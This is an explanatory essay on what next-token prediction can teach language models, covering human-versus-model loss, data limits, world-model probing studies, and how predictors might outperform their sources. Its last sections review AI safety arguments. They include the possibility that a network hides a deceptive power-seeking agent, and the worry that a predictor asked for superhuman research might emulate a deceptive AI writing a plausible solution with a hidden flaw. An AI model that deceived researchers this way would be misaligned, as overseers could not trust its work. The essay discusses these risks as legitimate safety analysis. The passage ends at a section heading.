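Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured human prediction around 1950. As *Experiments on predictability of word in context* describes, Shannon took passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and asked a reader to guess the next letter until she got it right. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* gives the formulas that turn the guesses into limits on the entropy. If p_r is the share of letters that took r guesses, the entropy per character lies between

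Σ r (p_r − p_(r+1)) log₂ r and −Σ p_r log₂ p_r.

For instance, if a reader needed one guess for 80 per cent of letters, two for 10 per cent and three for the rest, the entropy would be between 0.48 and 0.92 bits per character. The guesses of Shannon's reader gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3.

WebText2 averages 4.3 characters per token. At that rate, Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 nats per token is 0.57 bits per character, and the re-fitted floor is 0.61. The conversion is rough because DeepMind used a different tokenizer and different text. Still, both floors are near the bottom of Shannon's range, so a model at the floor would probably predict text better than Shannon's reader did.

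Branwen's assumption that GPT-3 had about twice the loss of a human came from two comparisons in a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The first used a human perplexity of 12 on a collection of news sentences, and the second used OpenAI's figure of 1 to 2 for humans on LAMBADA, a word-guessing test.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found serious problems with both figures. For the news sentences, researchers had asked people to rate how human various sentences looked, not to predict text. They then fitted a curve to the ratings of weak language models and extended it far beyond the data. OpenAI gave no source for its LAMBADA figure, and the test contains only words that people had already managed to guess.

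Shlegeris and colleagues therefore had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token in ordinary web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. The participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. GPT-Neo, an open model with only 125 million parameters, scored higher than every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Unfamiliar tokens explain some of the gap between people and models, since it narrowed considerably on tokens that were whole words.

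A second experiment estimated people's loss. Asking someone for 50,000 probabilities at every position would be impractical, so the website showed two candidates, the real next token and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. From 1,640 such comparisons, the researchers estimated the probability that people gave to the true token. People's estimated loss was higher than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This result is weaker than the first because it covers only 120 passages, players could choose from only 11 probabilities, and some found the scoring confusing. Poor calibration may explain part of people's high loss.

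Small models can win at this game and still write badly because prediction and writing are different tasks. A person who writes "the house was" needs only one sensible continuation, but a predictor has to know how often writers continue with "large", "big", "built" or "on". It also benefits from knowing how common thousands of surnames are. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models store more general knowledge than people, and that a model that predicts better than people may still plan badly.

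The experiments undercut Branwen's argument that models would have to learn to think in order to close their gap with people. Even models that could barely write a coherent story had a lower average loss than people, because their gains on trivia and word frequencies outweighed their poor reasoning. Hardly anyone noticed that models had passed human-level loss by 2019.

Branwen's strongest claim concerned a model that predicts every passage as well as a person could. Average loss can't test that, because a model could be far ahead of people on most tokens and far behind on the few that depend on a deduction. The argument about the floor still applies, since those tokens add to the model's excess loss and it would have to get them right to reach the floor. By then its loss would be well below any person's, so human scores can't be used to identify when it learned to reason.

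### How much text there is

Under Hoffmann's formula, lowering the loss takes more text as well as more parameters. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that between 2026 and 2032, training sets would become about as large as the total stock of public text written by people. This could happen slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than Hoffmann's ratio recommends, which they often do because smaller models are cheaper to run.

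A laboratory that runs short can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues measured what this is worth in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They replaced the number of tokens in Hoffmann's formula with an effective number, in which each repetition counts for less than the one before:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant fitted to experiments. If R* is 15, four passes are equivalent to 3.7 passes over fresh text, 16 are equivalent to about 10, and further repetition can never bring the total above 16. This agrees with the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) that up to four passes do almost no harm, useful gains continue to about 16, and gains end at around 40. Adding computer code to the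 training data allowed a further doubling.

In Muennighoff's formula, extra repetitions can become useless but never harmful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), however, models with 300 million parameters were trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens, and their loss eventually went back up as they began to memorise the text. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this too, but left most such runs out of their fit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that four passes is the right number only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained at about Chinchilla's ratio, and that larger models and larger amounts of text call for fewer. If that holds for the largest models, repetition will help them least, even though they are the models for which laboratories most need it.

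Better training methods can recover some of the loss. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) showed that results depend heavily on how much text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, which earlier studies had mostly ignored. The best settings can require so many sequential adjustments that training takes impractically long. These experiments used at most 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion different tokens, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) proposed a formula that accounts for memorisation and the price of data. Under this formula, the optimal collection shrinks and the number of passes rises as text becomes more expensive.

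None of this comes close to what reaching the floor would require. To cut the part of Chinchilla's excess loss that comes from limited text by a factor of ten, a laboratory would need 3,700 times as much text by the original formula, or 5 quadrillion tokens. The re-fit lowers this to 540 times, or about 760 trillion tokens. Patel and Han mention hundreds of trillions of tokens for today's largest runs, so the lower figure is no longer absurd, but a model trained on that much text would still be well short of fooling an ideal judge for a single page. If Gao's scenario means scaling up the same recipe, a model could run out of human text before it gets near the floor. A laboratory can avoid this by finding methods that learn more from each token, which changes the constants in the formula, or by training on text that people didn't write.

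## 2022–2026: Do models learn the process, or only the text?

Loss doesn't show whether a model represents what causes its text or only patterns in the text, so researchers train models on data whose hidden causes they know exactly. They examine the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes input. Strong evidence that a model represents a hidden cause would be an internal state that tracks the cause, changes the predictions in the expected way when researchers alter that state, and still works in conditions the training data didn't cover.

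The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained to extract one fact from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The better experiments therefore also edit the activations and check what the model predicts next.

### A game board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, which flips it to the other colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small Transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, giving it only the list of squares played in each game and not the board or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.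 Memorised games can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the model's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time on games it had never seen.

A two-layer probe could read the contents of each square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, against about 26 per cent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed. Judged against the altered board, the model's new predicted moves averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, so the model was probably not relying on similar games it had memorised.

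Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes work on the same model if they distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features.

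Othello is an easy case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas someone who reads a letter can only estimate what its writer knows and intends. To predict text well, a model would need to track several possibilities at once and revise them with each word.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers learn the process that produces their training data. The researchers generated the data with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and produce a token at each move. They trained the network only on the tokens.

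One of their examples produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are "about to produce 0", "about to produce 1" and "about to produce a random bit". An observer who knows the process but not where it started can work out the following probabilities:

| Tokens seen | About to produce 0 | About to produce 1 | About to produce a random bit | Chance that the next token is 1 |
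|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each row is a belief state, a probability for every hidden state given the tokens so far. After a token x, the belief η changes to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of producing x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different ones for later tokens. After "0, 1" the token after next is certainly 0, while after "1, 0" it could be either. A predictor that ignored the difference would do worse one step later.

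For the main experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a process with three hidden states and three tokens. An ideal observer's belief about the hidden state is a set of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs the observer can reach form a fractal, because the same updates apply again and again. Shai and colleagues trained a Transformer on the tokens and recorded the 64 numbers in its final layer for each input. They then fitted a linear map from those numbers to the ideal observer's beliefs, and the map's output reproduced the fractal.

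The controls matter because a flexible enough fit can produce almost any shape. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and models with lower loss represented it more accurately. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map put every point in the middle of the triangle.

They also used a process that produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between these states in the network's activations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95), but poorly matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept information that would only become useful later. This information was spread across several layers, none of which contained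 all of it.

This is the most direct evidence for Gao's idea that a predictor can learn the process behind its data. But infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce exactly the same stream of tokens, and no predictor can determine which one did. A model can learn the smallest set of distinctions needed to predict future tokens, which fits Gao's qualification that it would learn the process only in as much detail as text reveals. The processes were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and the researchers didn't test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs.

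### From toy processes to ordinary text

Ordinary text has so many hidden causes that a full belief state wouldn't fit into any model's activations. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues suggest how a model might save space. They ran five hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data showed there were five. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. During training, the network's activity shrank to about 10 dimensions. When the processes were linked, tracking them separately made predictions worse, but networks still started that way and added dimensions later. A model of text might similarly track the topic, the speaker and the mood separately at first, and learn later how they affect each other.

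*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved the test closer to real language. Gemma 2, an open model from Google, wrote ordinary text while a program pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction was the hidden state, which lasted about 20 tokens on average before changing to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea trained a new model with 110 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of this text, without labels. A probe could then identify the active direction 58 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, and an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made was right 76 per cent of the time.

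The new model had also learned how the state moves. Its internal representations of the eight states contained a ring in the correct order, which fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. A control model trained on text where the state could jump to any of the other seven had no such ring. Each token gave only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the hidden state, so a model can learn to track a cause that has a faint effect on the text.

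Evidence from models trained on real text is thinner. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes curved surfaces in language models' activations that encode beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution. Editing the activations along the curve changes a belief with fewer side effects than editing them in a straight line. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 for groups of features that might represent a belief over three or more alternatives. Five of the 13 candidate groups predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group did, while none of the three random control groups did.

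Edits to the activations also gave some support to only one of those five, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Even these edits worked only slightly better than edits to the best random group. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Grammatical person is very different from a writer's knowledge or plans, which Gao's scenario would require a model to represent.

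### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a model can predict almost perfectly while its outputs imply a world that could not exist. They trained Transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97 per cent of the time, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from the model's activations.

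"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that, in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model behaves as if it had the correct world model if it always gives every legal next token a positive probability and every illegal one zero. But a model that nearly meets this condition can still be far from having the correct world model. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it stores nothing about the board.

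Vafa and colleagues therefore checked whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same place. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's predicted turn with another legal one.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Treats two routes to the same place alike (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
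| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with detours at 50% of turns | 0% | 97% |

When the researchers drew the street map implied by a model's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. This happened even for the model trained on random walks. They also drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate, and it looked much more like Manhattan.

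The detours are a small-scale example of the problem Gao worried about in text-only models, since the two models in the table look equally good until something blocks the usual route. Gao added that an AI built from a language model might change the world enough to make the model fail, in which case no one could have foreseen the failure by testing the model on existing text.

The type of data seems to matter more than the amount. Random walks constantly show what happens after a wrong turn, which shortest routes rarely do. The random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-route model and saw far more text, so comparing those two alone can't settle the question. But the researchers also trained a model of the larger size on shortest routes through a map with slightly altered distances, using 14 times as much text as the ordinary shortest-route model. It handled detours no better, producing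 valid routes only 3 per cent of the time when detours affected 10 per cent of turns.

Othello-GPT followed the same pattern. The version trained on random games passed the new tests and kept playing legally after forced moves, while a version trained on championship games failed immediately. The championship version was trained on far fewer games, and those games were also less varied, because experts avoid most of the positions that the rules allow. Human text is likewise a small selection of what people could write, though the internet is far more varied than a collection of taxi routes.

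A bad implied map doesn't prove that the model contains a bad map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) re-examined the taxi model and argued that a model with a faithful map can fail in the same way if the mechanisms that locate it on the map go wrong. This matters for Gao's argument because a model might learn much of the process behind its data and still use that knowledge unreliably. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in language models given seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted different further clues for each set, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

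### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a Transformer trained on orbits would learn the law of gravity. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

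They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on each planet. If the model had represented Newton's law internally, a few examples should have been enough. Its force predictions were poor, and a program that searches for formulas fitted a different law to them in each of five samples. One law made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19 × mass)) and not on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law all five times.

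Three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly in a small version of the test, which covered only five solar systems. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The masses stay the same within a solar system, so the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant, and a single known force determines all the others. The models had certainly seen Newton's law in their training text, but the prompt didn't tell them that the numbers were forces, so they may have failed to recognise when the law applied.

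*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure of the specially trained model to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Neighbouring bins began as unrelated symbols. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, the model had only a rough representation of which bins were close together, so it lacked the reliable distances it needed to compute gravity.

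Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The model now predicted orbits well, but what it represented depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less accurately. Two positions are enough to compute the next one using Newton's law, so restricting the model to two favoured a solution based on force.

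The model that saw 100 positions also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. In this case, reducing the error led away from the law that had generated the data. Vafa and colleagues had left out the pull of planets on each other, so every orbit in their data was an ellipse and a model lost no accuracy by representing only ellipses. In Gao's terms, the data had too little resolution for learning gravity to improve predictions. Data on comets deflected by Jupiter, or on spacecraft firing their engines, would have helped a model more to learn about forces, but nobody in these studies tried that.

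The 2025 study also suggests that partial knowledge can be useful. When the researchers trained Othello models further to output the board, the models often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one. They had learned enough of the board to predict the next token. Even so, a Transformer first trained to predict moves then reached 96 per cent accuracy at identifying which player had more discs, compared with 75 per cent for one trained from scratch.

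### How the data shape the curve

These failures show that training moves a model towards the distribution of its data, which may not be what engineers want. A model trained on general web text gains more from learning the style of thousands of forums than from learning research mathematics, which is rare there. If engineers add more mathematics, a smaller model can learn it, even though the subject is no easier. The failures don't rule out prediction leading to a model of causes, since the same method succeeded when the data were varied enough or the design suited the problem.

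How the loss falls also depends on the data. A million tosses of one biased coin contain only one thing to learn, the coin's bias, so a model would reach its minimum loss almost at once. If all the useful patterns were too fine for any affordable model to detect, the data would look like noise and the loss would hardly move. Loss can keep falling over many orders of magnitude of scale only if there is something to learn at every level of detail. Text has this property because its rarer patterns are each less useful but far more numerous. We may therefore learn more from a smooth scaling curve about the variety of text than about whether a model has learned what produces it.

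### People as the process

The process that produces most text is a person. The closest direct test of whether a model can learn that process is Centaur, which the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz and a large team published in 2025. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which recorded more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. On participants left out of the training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or added an option.

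Critics doubted that Centaur had learned how people think. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a test where people manage about seven. Researchers at Zhejiang University removed the task instructions, or replaced them with an order to always give the same answer, and Centaur still often predicted participants' original choices better than the psychologists' models did. A person given the new order would have followed it. Centaur seems to have relied partly on regularities in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat an option that has just produced a reward. It predicted best with the original instructions, so it was also using them to some extent.

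Centaur's low loss is good evidence that a language model can learn a great deal about what people choose. But like the evidence from the taxi routes, it comes mostly from situations similar to the training data, and the model behaved least like a person when the critics changed the situation. A list of choices also leaves out most of the participant's thinking. An essay or a worked proof reveals more of its writer's reasoning, so representing that reasoning would help a model more in predicting the text. But nobody has an ideal observer of human thought to compare the model with.

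## 2021–2026: What a near-perfect predictor of human text could do, and whether it would be safe

A language model that came close to the loss floor and had learned the process that produces human text would continue any passage much as the people who write such passages would. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether this would make it more capable than people, and whether anyone could use it safely.

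### The case for a human ceiling

In a 2020 forum discussion of GPT-3, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked how someone could get a language model to design a cheap fusion generator. Nobody knows how to build one, so most supposed explanations are by cranks or novelists. A model that predicts text well would therefore continue such an explanation with bad physics or science fiction. Wentworth concluded that it would be hard to get a model trained to mimic people to write something people can't, even if the model had the ability.

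Another participant asked why anyone should expect the model's ability to exceed people's. When the author of a training text gets a sum wrong, a model that confidently predicts the right answer has a higher loss than one that predicts the mistake. Wentworth replied that a model could at least combine abilities that no one person has all of, such as fluency in a great many languages.

The same participant suggested avoiding the problem with a better prompt, such as the letterhead of a university press release announcing a breakthrough. But this has the same weakness as the fusion example, because real press releases often exaggerate and a good predictor would reproduce the exaggeration.

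Gao accepted in 2021 that a system that emulates people has an inherent limit, but thought the limit was high enough not to matter much. A model might emulate a group of people working together, or Einstein with the combined knowledge of humanity and 1,000 times the speed, so that a year of thinking would take less than nine hours. Such a system could do far more than any person, even if it never had an idea that a person couldn't have.

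### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued that learning from human text doesn't limit a model to human intelligence. One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. A computer can calculate the hash almost instantly, but nobody has a practical way to work backwards from it to the text. Writing a web page that prints a hash followed by the text that produced it takes no special ability, but predicting that text from the hash would require reversing the function.

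Less extreme cases are common. Scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing the results, while a model has to predict them from the description of the experiment. An author may spend a day on a paragraph that a model has to predict with one pass through its layers for each token. Even human mistakes can be hard to predict, because someone who knows which error you are about to make probably understands both the problem and you. Yudkowsky points out that an actor who plays your errors convincingly need not be as prone to them as you are.

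The post ends by saying that predicting text is harder than "being an actual human". A critic in the comments objected that the comparison makes no sense, because brains also predict, and perfectly predicting what a person's eyes will see next is as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. Neither people nor models do their own task perfectly, so any comparison depends on how well each has to perform. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the claim that models can't become smarter than the text they imitate. His examples are enough to rebut that claim, since a model could keep lowering its loss by improving at these tasks long after it had passed human ability.

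They don't show that a real model would predict this accurately. Other commenters doubted that any affordable network could, and noted that text contains a huge number of easier patterns to learn first. Passages that require forecasting an experiment's result are also a small share of all text, so a model could be very close to the loss floor and still forecast experiments no better than a scientist.

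Another objection, which one commenter attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that good predictions don't guarantee good long answers. When a model writes, it treats its own earlier words as if a person had written them. If it writes in a chess commentary that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, it may continue as though this were true, and its text may become less and less like its training text. With a 0.1 per cent chance of such a mistake at each token, only 37 per cent of 1,000-token answers would be free of mistakes, and almost no 10,000-token answers would be.

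This calculation assumes that the model never corrects itself. Another commenter pointed out that people also make false starts and fix them, and that ChatGPT could sometimes do the same. Later models that reason at length before answering are much better at correcting themselves, so the objection doesn't set a fixed limit on how long a correct answer can be.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, agreed that a predictor would become much smarter than people in the limit. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking internally, while working out what a person would say, or in the human reasoning it predicts and writes out. To test this, we could ask a model directly how a news story will end, and separately have it write out an expert's reasoning about the same story. If writing out the reasoning gives better forecasts, much of the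 model's useful ability comes from reproducing human reasoning. People could then read and check that reasoning, but the limits of human reasoning would also matter more. If the direct answers are better, the model can do more than people can, by a process they can't follow.

### How far averaging out mistakes can go

A model can outperform its sources without any of this. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small Transformers on records of chess games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the moves and the final result of each game, with no picture of the board and no rules. The players in the three training sets were rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

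The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached about 1,500. A player with a 500-point rating advantage can expect to score roughly 95 per cent of the available points, so the first model was far stronger than the players it was trained on, but only when the researchers changed how they chose moves from its predictions.

A setting called temperature controls this choice. At temperature 1, a program picks moves at random with the probabilities the model gives them. At lower temperatures it favours the most likely moves, and near zero it always picks the most likely one. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split equally among six blunders. A perfect predictor gives the best move a probability of 40 per cent and each blunder 10 per cent. At temperature 1 it plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, like the average player.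 Near temperature zero it plays the best move every time, because that move would win a vote among the players.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, when every player is equally likely to face any position, a perfect predictor at temperature 1 can't beat the best player, because its average score is the average of everyone's scores. In this setting, any improvement on the best player comes from how people use the predictions.

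Voting helps only when people make different mistakes. If 45 per cent of players make the same tempting blunder and 40 per cent find the best move, the model at low temperature blunders every time. This may be why the third model failed to surpass its 1,500-rated players. In common positions, the moves in its training games varied less than those in weaker players' games. The researchers suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random errors.

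In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two other ways a model could outperform the people who wrote its training text. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about them. Each expert knew some of the facts and was wrong about others.

| How the model can do better | What the experts knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
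| Averaging out errors | Each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and made different random mistakes | The model answered over 80% of questions correctly |
| Relying on specialists | Each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about those | Nearly perfect, given enough experts |
| Combining knowledge | Each question needed two facts that no single expert knew | 34% correct, against 20% for simple guessing methods |

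In the second case, experts could share misconceptions, so a simple vote might fail. The model still learned the right answers because people who knew a subject wrote about it more often than people who didn't. Its accuracy fell when the experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

The third case is the hardest, and the closest to producing new knowledge. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, and both facts are needed to work out the birthplace of the company's founder. The model could recall nearly all the separate facts but usually failed to combine them. Training on more varied wording raised its score from 34 to 37 per cent. Letting it write down the intermediate step, such as the founder's name, raised it to over 60 per cent.

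Averaging and specialisation can give a model the best answer that some group of people already has. Combining facts can go further, because much research connects results that different people know. But Zhang and colleagues say their chess result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert, and Abreu and colleagues' framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. Today's AI systems find results that no person had found, but laboratories trained them with reinforcement learning as well as prediction.

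### The predictor and its characters

Whether a strong predictor would be safe depends partly on what kind of system it is. The blog post *Janus Simulators* describes three designs that writers on AI safety discussed in the 2010s. An agent pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie carries out orders, and an oracle answers questions. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that models like GPT-3 are none of these.

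janus compares such a model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how a situation develops, but they don't share the aims of the people and animals in it. Similarly, a prompt describes a situation, and the model repeatedly predicts what comes next. The situation may include characters who plan, lie or argue with each other. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. A single model can write a detective and the murderer who is trying to escape, and its predictions don't depend on wanting either of them to win.

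janus argues that a predictor can produce characters with any goals and any level of competence, up to the limit of its own ability. A better predictor therefore doesn't have to produce better or cleverer characters.

The essay also gives a reason to expect that the predictor itself has no dangerous goals. In pretraining, the text is fixed in advance, so the model's predictions don't affect what it sees next. Training therefore can't reward it for things that an agent that cared about predicting well might do, such as steering a conversation towards easier text, resisting being switched off or acquiring more computers.

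This argument concerns what training rewards, and it can't rule out everything a network might contain. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues list many possible explanations for a language model's abilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, and a deceptive agent seeking power. Any of these might predict the training text well. The researchers thought pretraining was relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and hoped that examining the network's internals would help rule one out.

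### Gao's four routes

Gao's 2021 post considered four ways to use a strong predictor. The aim was a system safe enough to help researchers work out how to control an arbitrarily powerful AI. Gao didn't expect any of the four methods to achieve that control.

**Extracting a model of human values.** A model that has learned how people think should have learned a lot about what they value. Researchers might find the part of the network that holds this knowledge, or train the model a little further on ethical judgements in the hope that it would draw on the same knowledge. They could then use it to judge another AI's actions. Gao found this route the most interesting and gave it about a 10 per cent chance. The post gave no number for the other routes.

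The extracted model might work only on ordinary cases and fail once another AI searched for actions that scored highly on it. Wentworth had described a related problem in the 2020 discussion. If engineers train a model to predict which photographs people label "koala", the most accurate model reproduces the labellers' mistakes. Likewise, a model trained on what people say about their values may learn to predict what they say, even when that differs from what they value.

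One proposal is to have the model emulate Einstein or a team of researchers. Its safety depends on how closely the model reproduces those people and how much we would trust them. Gao noted that people have biases and can be corrupted, but still thought they were safer than many alternatives.

**Amplifying human judgement.** In one version, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, each working on a smaller part. Engineers then train a new model to give the team's answers, and repeat the process with the new model. In another, called debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Both depend on whether people can judge a hard problem by looking at manageable pieces of it. Gao considered this the most established route and was cautiously optimistic.

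**Answering questions.** Gao thought people were most likely to end up with a question-answering system by default, since GPT-3 already answered questions with little prompting. One proposal was to limit the system to science, in the hope that it would never learn enough about people to deceive them. But that conflicts with the strong-capabilities scenario, in which a model becomes capable by learning about the people who write text. Engineers would have to remove most human writing from the training data, which would also remove much of what was supposed to make the model capable.

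The first route, and probably the second, also needs the model to represent people internally, which a text-only model wouldn't do. Gao therefore saw a very capable text-only model as the worst case for safety.

### Predicting a text that a dangerous AI wrote

Hubinger and colleagues examined in more detail the idea of using a predictor to emulate researchers. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead to text, some of which ends up in the training data. The model treats a prompt as words the camera has recorded and predicts the words that follow.

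A prompt can therefore specify what a document looks like but not whether it is true. The researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. They couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt or only a prediction of how such a report would sound.

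To get better research from a predictor, people have to describe more impressive documents, and this creates the main danger. As AI systems improve, they write more of the world's text, so a good predictor has to assign some probability to an AI having written the document. That probability rises as the document further exceeds what people could have written.

For example, suppose that a model gives a probability of one in a million to people having solved some very hard problem by a certain date. It gives one in 100,000 to an AI having written a document that looks like a human solution. Both are unlikely. But if the prompt says that the document exists, and these are the only explanations, the probability that an AI wrote it is

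(1/100,000) / (1/100,000 + 1/1,000,000) = 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

The model would then mostly predict what that AI would write. If the AI was trying to deceive its readers, an accurate prediction might be a plausible solution with a hidden flaw, even if the predictor had no harmful goal of its own. The numbers are invented, and the model might instead make predictions for a world in which human research had advanced faster. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this would reduce the danger.

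One proposal is to ask the model for the work of people in situations without advanced AI. Labelling every training document with its date and web address would help, because a prompt could then specify a trustworthy source. Engineers could also remove information that makes the desired situation look implausible. But a model that predicts only what people might write today can produce only work that people today might plausibly have done, so human ability would again limit it. Asking for research from 2050 might raise that limit, but a realistic prediction of 2050 may include many powerful AI systems.

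The paper calls it "highly unsafe" to ask a predictive model to predict itself or another AI. Yet companies do roughly this when they present a language model as an AI assistant. The model's training text contains decades of fiction about AI systems that turn against people, which could affect how it plays the assistant.

### From predictor to assistant

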